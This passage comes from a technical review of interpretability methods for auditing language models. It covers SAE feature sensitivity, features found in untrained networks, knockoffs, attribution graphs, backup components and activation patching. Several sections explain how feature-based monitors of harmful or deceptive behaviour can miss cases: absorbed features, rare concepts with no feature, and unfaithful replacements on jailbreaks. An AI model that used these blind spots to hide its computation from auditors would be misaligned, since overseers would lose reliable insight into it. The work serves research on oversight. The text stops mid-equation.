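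These counts are somewhat noisy. With ten passages per feature, a feature that fires on 70% of similar text has about a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, so some of the 82 may be better than they look. Scores of 0.2 or less are less likely to occur by chance, because even a feature that fires half the time has only about a 5% chance of scoring that low. Tian and colleagues suggest that three of the eight features at zero may have scored that way because the new passages began with the words that should have activated the feature, with no context before them.

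Bad writing by the language model probably doesn't explain why some generated passages failed to activate a feature. Annotators compared single passages with a feature's real examples, without knowing where each passage came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated". At least one of the researchers was among the annotators, but blinding makes this less of a concern.

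Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. It was higher in SAEs with more active features per token. Both trends match what Chanin and colleagues found for absorption, which Tian and colleagues regard as one cause of low sensitivity. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven SAE designs in a second collection, including the Matryoshka SAE, a design meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries.

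All these averages describe a favorable selection of features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature for which they could not find 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and any that failed to fire on more than a tenth of its own examples once these were cut to short passages. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled from the main SAE passed. In the second collection, the filter removed 36% of the features and raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. The filter is reasonable, since a feature that needs a long context would fail on short passages for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. But it leaves the sensitivity of the other four fifths of the main SAE's features unknown, including the rare ones.

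### What a "harmful request" feature can miss

Suppose an SAE has a general feature labeled "harmful requests" and a narrower one for explosives, and the narrower one has absorbed part of the general one. A company's logs contain 1,000 harmful requests, 300 of them about explosives. The general feature fires on the other 700 and nothing else. An auditor who reads the flagged conversations finds that all of them are harmful and may reasonably conclude that the feature works.

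The auditor then applies the feature to the logs of another product, where ten people have asked about explosives and nobody has made any other harmful request. The feature never fires. If it missed 30% of harmful requests at random, the chance of missing all ten would be about 6 in a million, so the lack of firing would be strong evidence that there were no harmful requests. With absorption, the feature is certain to miss all ten, and collecting more logs doesn't help because it misses the same kind of request every time.

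Tian and colleagues' test might not catch this either, because it checks whether the feature fires on text similar to its known examples, none of which would be about explosives. A feature could score 100% and still miss much of what the label "harmful requests" covers, so their figures are better evidence about the features than about the labels an auditor reads. Writing test requests from the label, as Huang and colleagues did for neurons, and including several kinds of harm would be safer. If the auditor has enough labeled examples, a probe may be a better detector than any single feature, as it was for first letters.

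### Features from untrained networks

Random directions in BERT had top examples about as readable as those of its neurons. SAE features might avoid this problem, since training the SAE should find directions that matter. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on untrained networks.

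They used language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the residual stream of the ordinary model and of several altered versions:

- one with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- one with the same treatment except that it kept the trained word embeddings
- the model as it was before its first training step
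- a control with trained weights, in which each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared

The control matters because it destroys any consistent link between words and activations, so nobody should be able to label its features.

Each SAE kept the 32 highest scores on each token. A language model wrote labels for 100 randomly chosen features per SAE. It then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the feature had fired. The researchers scored these judgments on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

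In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and randomized scores were further apart in the small models. This fits an earlier, more reassuring check by Bricken and colleagues, who shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

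The features themselves did differ. For each one, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activation, across its top examples, that falls on token $t$. A feature that fires on only one token has an $H$ of zero, and $H$ grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In trained networks, $H$ rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomized networks it stayed low. Trained networks also had some features that fired on many different tokens and still had good label scores. In randomized networks, features spread over more tokens generally had worse labels.

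For example, one feature from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network fired on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Its automatic label began with nouns for people who train others, which describes the coaches but not the shoes. A feature in layer 8 of the trained model fired on "Development" and "Authority" in the names of economic development bodies, and its label was about economic concepts and growth.

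Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations for the high scores. Language may already have the structure that SAEs are designed to find, since any given word or concept is rare, and a random network may preserve that structure. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list with few nonzero entries, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. The feature directions change from the columns of $D$ to the columns of $WD$, but the same few entries of $z$ are active. An SAE could find much the same features before and after the multiplication.

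The other possibility is that random networks create or strengthen this structure. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output from fewer active features than they needed for the input. The output was almost as easy to reconstruct when the input was random noise. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations but did not determine which matters more in real transformers.

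A feature that fires on "trainers" in an untrained network is partly real, since the network's activations do carry that word. But it isn't evidence of anything the network has learned. If an audit finds a feature that fires on the word "bomb", the finding may show only that the word was in the prompt.

Bricken and colleagues answered this worry by pointing out that an SAE is trained only on a layer's activations, with no information about how the rest of the network uses them. If switching a feature off changes the output in a way that fits its label, structure in the text alone can't explain the change. This is a good reason to ask for causal evidence as well as a label score.

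### SAEs with random parts

Causal tests can also be too easy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version and the encoder's weights in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions started at random values and could move only while their cosine similarity to the starting point stayed at least 0.8.

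The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The reconstruction scores are for the JumpReLU SAE design, and the other results are for the BatchTopK design.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Label score (chance is 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | about 30% of features above 0.7 |
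| Best single feature as a classifier (chance is 0.5) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing a fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The causal editing test changes features on a word such as "Paris" so that the model outputs Japan as the city's country, and checks whether the model still outputs French as the language spoken there. The soft-frozen SAE did at least as well on this test as the fully trained one.

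The versions with fully random parts were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so the results don't show that trained features are no better than random ones. Soft-frozen features also still learn. Each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves 36% of its squared length free to learn, and the encoder trains normally. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. Still, keeping every direction close to a random starting point barely changed the test scores.

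The classifier result is the most relevant to winner-take-all summaries because the test picks the one feature out of an SAE's 73,728 that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. With so many candidates, the best feature was right 65% of the time even when the encoder was random. An auditor who searches a large dictionary for a "deception" feature should likewise expect the best match to look fairly good even if the SAE has learned nothing about deception.

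The label score in these experiments was also unlikely to detect missed cases. A language model used the label to sort 50 passages on which the feature fired from 50 random ones on which it didn't. Like the random excerpts used to score GPT-4's labels, 50 random passages will seldom include a rare concept, so the score may not drop even if the feature misses most instances of its concept.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data, so they knew which concepts the SAEs should find. They mixed 3,200 concepts into lists of 100 numbers, with some concepts far more common than others. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, nearly all of them among the most common, while reconstructing 71% of the variance. The fourth, which keeps exactly $k$ features active on every input, recovered 43%. If real SAEs behave similarly, a rare but dangerous concept may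 have no feature at all.

### Comparing findings with random networks

Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and used standard methods to find areas of its brain that seemed to respond. They tested so many areas that some seemed to respond by chance, and they deliberately did not correct for this.

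Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found parts of its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard correction for the number of tests would remove those correlations, but not the harder cases, where an effect is far larger than chance but no larger than a random network would produce. For example, a label score of 0.85 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but it means little if features from an untrained network also average 0.85.

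Their remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and to run the whole analysis again on randomized networks. In a simple version, an auditor gets a score $s$ from the real model and scores $s_1, \dots, s_R$ from $R$ randomized copies, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : s_r \ge s\}}{R + 1}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". With 19 copies, the smallest possible value is 0.05. This gets expensive if every copy needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours each on one GPU, so 19 of them would take about 230 GPU-hours for a single layer of a small model.

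The right kind of randomization depends on the claim. To test whether a finding was already present in the embeddings, an auditor can keep the trained embeddings and randomize everything else. An auditor can also reset a single block or use a partly trained version of the model. When Méloux and colleagues applied such a test to probes, it eliminated some false findings and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

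They call this a low bar, because a finding can beat every random network and still be wrong. Incompatible explanations may fit the same activations equally well, and then more data of the same kind won't show which is right. They recommend restricting what counts as an acceptable explanation, or running more targeted interventions on the network. The measurement may also not match the claim. For example, a classifier that can read a concept from a layer shows that the information is there, but not that the network computes or uses it.

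### An attempt to limit false discoveries

An auditor who tests 32,768 features for a link with some behavior at the usual 5% threshold should expect about 1,600 to pass by chance, even if none is relevant. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tried to control these false positives with a statistical method called knockoffs.

The method gives each feature a decoy. A decoy is a column of made-up activations that correlates with the other features in the same way as the real one, but has no link of its own to the outcome. A classifier then predicts the outcome from the features and decoys together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight it gives to feature $j$ and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight it gives to the decoy, the feature's score is

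$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

A feature with no real link to the outcome is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of features scoring $-t$ or lower therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones score $t$ or higher. The method picks the smallest threshold $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

so that on average no more than 10% of the selected features are false discoveries.

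Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE for a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews rated positive or negative. Of 512 features, 129 passed. For 129 to pass, at most 11 features can have scored equally far below zero. If the guarantee holds, about 13 of the 129 may be false.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the decoys, which Enkhbayar generated as if activations followed a bell curve. SAE activations don't, because a typical feature is zero most of the time. Enkhbayar also limited the candidates to the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768, which excluded the other 98%. A rare feature could not have been among the 129, however closely it tracked sentiment.

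Some of the roughly 75% of candidates that failed may still carry relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that none do. The method limits how many irrelevant features it selects, but it can miss any number of relevant ones. If two features carry nearly the same information, the classifier may give most of the weight to one, and the other may then fail.

Passing a knockoff test doesn't show that the model uses a feature either. A feature from an untrained network that fires on the word "terrible" could easily pass, because the word predicts a bad review. Knockoffs protect against coincidence, but an auditor also needs a comparison with random networks to avoid mistaking a property of the text for something the model learned. An auditor who claims to have found a learned "deception" feature would need both checks, and would still have to ablate the feature to show that it affects what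 the model does.

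## Attribution: reading only the largest contributors

Labels and top examples describe when a unit fires. Auditors usually care more about how much the unit changes the output, which attribution scores estimate. But the highest-scoring units may account for less than half of the effect, and some large scores reflect damage that the test itself caused.

### Ablation effects and gradients

The most direct score is the ablation effect:

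$$E_i(x) = m(x) - m(x \mid a_i = c)$$

Here $m$ is a number computed from the output, and $c$ is zero or the unit's average activation. Each unit needs its own run of the model, so the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B require 458,752 runs per input. Gradient times activation approximates all these effects from a single backward pass, which calculates the derivatives layer by layer, starting from the output.

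The approximation fails when a unit's effect levels off. Suppose $m$ rises by 1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and the unit's activation is 5. Ablating the unit lowers $m$ by 1, but the derivative at 5 is zero, so gradient times activation scores the unit at zero. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the derivative over the path from 0 to 5. The average is 0.2, and multiplying it by 5 gives 1, which matches the ablation.

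### What a top-three list leaves out

Suppose a model prefers one answer to another by a margin of 8. Three units contribute 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, and fifty others contribute 0.1 each. The top three account for 3 of the 8, or 37.5%. If an auditor ablates all three, the margin falls to 5 and the model gives the same answer. It takes 37 units to account for 80% of the original margin.

Contributions can also be negative. If another thirty units contribute −0.1 each, the margin is 5, and the same top three make up 60% of it. But if we ignore signs, the contributions add up to 11, and the top three make up 27% of that. Both percentages are correct, so a share means little unless the auditor says which total it is based on.

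### Attribution graphs and the pruning rule

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended attribution to the effects units have on one another. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce what the MLP blocks add to the residual stream. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

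Putting the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder (10 million features) had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.

Since a 50% match is too low to rely on, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They correct the transcoder's errors and fix the attention patterns (which tokens each part of an attention block reads from) and normalization factors at their original values. These changes guarantee that the output matches exactly, so the match doesn't show that the two models work the same way.

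The attribution graph for a prompt has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder's errors and the candidate next tokens. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input before the threshold. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops there.

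To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if a token supplies 60% of a feature's input and the feature supplies 50% of the output's input, the path from the token through the feature to the output has an influence of 30%.

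The pruning rule keeps the most influential nodes until they hold about 80% of the total influence on the output, then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds by hand and that the values are arbitrary. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, they tried four thresholds:

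| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the inputs to influential nodes that comes from features and tokens, with errors and pruned nodes counted as missing. Even for an acronym, the default graph needs 55 nodes and leaves 30% of these inputs unexplained.

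The replacement score is a stricter measure, the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. The best transcoder in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) had an average completeness of 0.90 over 100 prompts but a replacement score of only 0.62. The other 38% of the influence started in error nodes, which nobody can interpret. A graph that keeps 80% of the influence may therefore explain less than 80% of the model's computation.

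Errors can also be concentrated in the prompts an auditor cares about. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a malware request written in garbled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from, although the graph did show that something was missing.

Other gaps are harder to see. The graphs don't explain why attention moved information from one token to another, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of the "B" next to the right date, but not how it identified that date. The graphs also omit suppressed features, even when their inactivity explains the answer.

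Despite these gaps, influence is a better guide than activation. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts, influence predicted the effect on the output best, followed by the direct edge to the output, then activation. Between pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier one. But when they changed a feature in both the local replacement model and the original, the results were only reasonably similar one layer later and diverged considerably after that.

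One reason may be that cross-layer transcoders favor short explanations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* trained them on a toy model that performs logical operations in a known way. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs. An auditor who finds no intermediate step in a graph therefore can't conclude that the model skips it.

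### Backup components

Ablation can miss an important unit if another unit compensates for its removal. Suppose unit A adds 3 to the margin, while unit B adds nothing when A is active and 2.7 when A is off. Ablating A then lowers the margin by only 0.3.

| Units switched off | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
| A | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |

An auditor who tests one unit at a time sees losses of 0.3 and 0 and concludes that neither unit matters much, although the two units together produce the whole margin.

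The best-known real case is in the smallest GPT-2. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, which are parallel parts of attention blocks, help copy the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the margin between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

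This happens in more than one task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer increased another layer's effect when a model recalled facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect, noisy compensation across ordinary training text in several models. Ablating a single component will therefore often understate its importance without hiding it completely.

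Gong and colleagues look for backups by removing a known set of heads and measuring how much each remaining head's ablation effect grows. On the GPT-2 task, this method ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method finds backups for the particular set removed. Its main drawback for an audit is that someone must first identify that set.

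*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the units that compensate for an ablated unit were already working against it, rather than lying dormant as backups. If A contributes 3 to the margin and B responds to A by contributing −1, the margin is 2. Ablating A also removes B's opposition, so the margin falls by 2 instead of 3.

To test this, they had four chat models judge whether statements were true while they weakened the signal in the main neurons step by step. A dormant backup should switch on only once the signal is weak enough. Instead, 68 of 81 units responded roughly in proportion to the signal, 52 of them in the opposing direction. This is good evidence for their account on this task, although it doesn't rule out dormant backups elsewhere. Under either account, an auditor should ablate units in groups as well as one at a time.

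The same experiment also offers some support for short lists. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that one or two neurons account for 53% to 57% of each model's verdict, but they got this figure by giving those neurons the activations they have on the opposite statement. Doing this to the whole model would reverse the verdict, a change of 200%. The neurons account for 26% to 28% of that change, which is still a lot for one or two neurons.

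### Massive activations and the most important SAE features

Backups make important units look unimportant. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite error, in which features seem very important mainly because of how the SAE happened to split one large signal.

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few of a layer's dimensions, usually on only a few tokens. Early MLP blocks produce them, and attention heads attend to those tokens by default. In the middle layers of the ten language models that Delisle and Tan studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

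This inflates reconstruction scores. If PC1 has a share $w$ of the variance, the fraction that an SAE leaves unexplained is

$$u = w\,u_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w)\,u_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. If PC1 holds 99% of the variance ($w = 0.99$) and the SAE misses 30% of the rest, it still explains 99.7% of the total. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. The reported error was about 890 times smaller than the error outside PC1.

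The effect on feature rankings matters more for audits. For most models, Delisle and Tan trained five SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose when they set each feature to zero. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in an SAE trained with another seed.

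In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of a random 50, although one would expect the most important features to recur most reliably. The table shows the percentage of features shared in seven of the models. The last two columns show the top 50 after two corrections.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, PC1-aligned features excluded | Top 50, PC1 bypass |
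|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4 | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7 | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1 | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

This happens because an SAE can build PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose an activation has 100 along PC1 and nothing else. A single feature pointing along PC1 can reconstruct it with an activation of 100. Two features pointing 60 degrees to either side of PC1 can also reconstruct it, each with an activation of 100, because each adds 50 along PC1 and about 87 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. An SAE trained with another seed might use two features that lean in completely different directions.

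If an auditor switches off one of the pair, the reconstruction gains 87 units of something that was never in the original activation. The language model's loss may rise sharply, which puts the feature at the top of the ranking. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top feature, which leaves PC1 intact. In four of the affected models, removing that part alone caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

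Delisle and Tan call the features that jointly build PC1 "tiles". Each SAE had between 38 and 106 of them, or about 1% of its active features. The SAEs limited the number of active features but not the size of their activations, so nothing in training favored the single feature over the pair. The activations total 100 for the single feature and 200 for the pair, so a penalty on activation size favors the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added a small one, the shared part of GPT-2's top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while reconstruction and sparsity changed by less than 1%.

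Their main remedy, PC1 bypass, is to subtract the PC1 part of each activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add PC1 back before the activation returns to the language model. In every model whose top features had been shared less often than average, the bypass raised the shared part of the top 50 features to at least 73%. It also reduced the error outside PC1 in all the models, by 0.8% to 33.9%.

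For an existing SAE, an auditor can exclude PC1-aligned features from the ranking without retraining. The rule is to drop feature $j$ if

$$\cos^2(d_j, v_1) \ge 0.01$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's direction and $v_1$ is PC1. This removed only 0.7% to 3.9% of the active features. In GPT-2, the average ablation effect of the top 50 fell to about a seventh of its previous value, so most of the apparent importance at the top of the list had come from tiles.

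The original list is unstable partly because the ablation sets features to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a feature's activation with another of its typical values wherever it fired, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 were shared even without the bypass, though only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's were. Ranking by gradient times activation did not help. Only 12.5% of GPT-2's top 50 were shared, and the figures were 45.5% and 16% for the two Gemma models, whose ablation rankings had been stable.

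Even a feature that recurs across seeds, and so isn't just an accident of training, may be a poor way to control the model's behavior. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" using five features from each top 50. When they excluded PC1-aligned features, the success rate rose from zero to 9% in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The size of the reconstruction problem also varies among published SAEs. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the error outside PC1 was only 2% to 5% larger than the reported error, but in Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice as large. Normalizing activations before training seems to explain much of the difference. An auditor can check a particular SAE by calculating its error with and without PC1.

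### Searching for one direction that changes the output

Instead of ranking existing units, researchers sometimes search for whichever direction changes the output most. They test a direction by activation patching, which means running the model on prompt B while giving part of its activation the value it had on prompt A. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\, v$$

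In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that patching along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. The direction has to combine a disconnected part and a dormant part. The disconnected part differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the network responds to it. The dormant part could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. The difference in the disconnected part determines how far the patch moves the activation along the direction, and this movement also changes the dormant part, which affects the output.

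Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. Without intervention, the second is zero, so the output is $x$ and comes entirely from the third. Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in values from $x = 5$ along the direction that weights the first two hidden values equally. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is the output the network normally gives for $x = 5$, even though the patch didn't change the third value.

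They found a similar case in GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that would make the model act as if the two names were swapped. Patching along the best direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer increased that preference by 8%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 141% to 128% (above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average).

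MLP layers have many disconnected dimensions that such a search could use. GPT-2's MLP output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the layer's activations have no effect on its output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations fail this test too. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third value carries the signal. But the output depends on the second and third values in the ratio 2 to 1, so part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ is disconnected. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this direction has only 20% of the original effect, so the output in the example above would be 1.8 instead of 5.

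Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 result shows very little. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. The measure behind the 46.7% figure can make a small change look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measure records a fall of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a consistent shift of this size from one of them still matters.

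The objection to the test is convincing, since the test rejects the right answer in the toy network. But both groups end up doubting that the MLP direction explains how GPT-2 handles the names. An auditor can reach the same doubt without splitting the direction, by comparing the effect of patching it with the effect of patching the whole layer. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the layer has none, the direction patch has probably created a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, although effects within the layer could also cancel.

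### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A replacement model can also match the original on the data used to check it but fail elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* with small transformers they trained to match brackets. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the second attention layer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

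They simplified the vectors that determine where this layer attends, for instance by keeping only the dimensions along which the vectors varied most. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

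Another simplification was literally winner-take-all, giving all the attention to the highest-scoring token. It was faithful on every test except sequences nested more deeply than those in training. On those sequences it did slightly better than the original, so an auditor relying on it would have thought the original more reliable than it was.

Friedman and colleagues saw similar gaps in models they trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger when a model had to copy a name from earlier in the code than when it had to predict a space or a common keyword. They suggest that simplification keeps the features with the most variance, which are enough for familiar cases, and loses weaker ones that matter in unfamiliar cases. The evidence comes from very small models with one component simplified at a time, so the gaps could be smaller or larger in a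 full replacement model.

Transcoders are also trained on a particular collection of text, so a close match to the model on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that a transcoder will match it on a jailbreak. Attribution graphs partly avoid this problem because Ameisen and colleagues build a new graph for each prompt and include the transcoder's errors on that prompt. The risk is greater when an auditor assumes that a mechanism found on a few ordinary prompts also operates on an unusual one.

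### Small, faithful circuits of neurons

One way to avoid errors in the replacement is to trace circuits, meaning sets of units that together produce a behavior, directly in the original model's neurons. Arora and colleagues did this with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. On subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents", about 200 neurons, or roughly one in 2,300 of the model's MLP neurons, were enough for nearly perfect results.

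After picking the neurons with the highest attribution scores, they fixed all the others at their average activation. Faithfulness is the share of the model's margin that survives:

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the margin with only the circuit active, $m(M)$ is the intact model's margin, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the margin with every neuron fixed. If $m(M) = 5$, $m(\varnothing) = 1$ and $m(C) = 4.8$, faithfulness is 0.95.

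They also did the reverse, holding the circuit fixed and leaving everything else active. They call this score completeness, but it is unrelated to Ameisen and colleagues' measure of the same name, and zero is best. This second test makes the result convincing, because the margin would have survived if backup neurons outside the circuit could take over, and little of it remained.

Earlier studies needed far more neurons for two reasons. Some used the outputs that an MLP block writes to the residual stream, which have no privileged basis, instead of the activations of its hidden units. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which treats the model's curved functions as straight lines around the current input. RelP found smaller circuits with one backward pass instead of the ten they used for integrated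 gradients. With both changes, neurons did about as well as SAE features.

Ameisen and colleagues found neurons much worse than transcoders, but they selected neurons by activation. Arora and colleagues point out that this leaves open how well neurons would do if selected by attribution. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) supports the case for neurons. It found that replacing a model's MLP blocks with transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more than replacing them with any version that kept a limited set of neurons.

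Subject-verb agreement is a simple behavior, but it still takes about 200 neurons. For a question that requires working out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the output score. They picked 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening, weakening or reversing a group's activations changed the model's answer for five of the six groups.

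Across 50 questions of this kind, changing the activation of just one of the 23, a "say a capital" neuron, could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. So a top contributor can be well worth knowing about. But the diagram of the Texas circuit shows only 9% of the neurons that passed the threshold, and Arora and colleagues chose them for their especially meaningful labels, not because they had the largest share of the effect.

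## The 2026 case for trusting a neuron's strongest firings

Arora and colleagues' small circuits suggested that researchers might not need to replace neurons with learned features. Later in 2026, several groups went further and argued that a neuron's strongest firings are a sound guide to what it does. If they are right, much of the trouble in the earlier cases came from old models, crude tools, or weak activations that hardly affect the output.

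Nick Cammarata, who worked on both the 2023 labels and the image-model research that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, makes the broadest version of the argument. From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles do one main job, though many of them also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are not yet understood.

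### Two poles per neuron

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. GPT-2's neurons never go far below zero, so only their positive pole needs a label. In most current language models, a neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, because its activation is a product of two numbers:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$$

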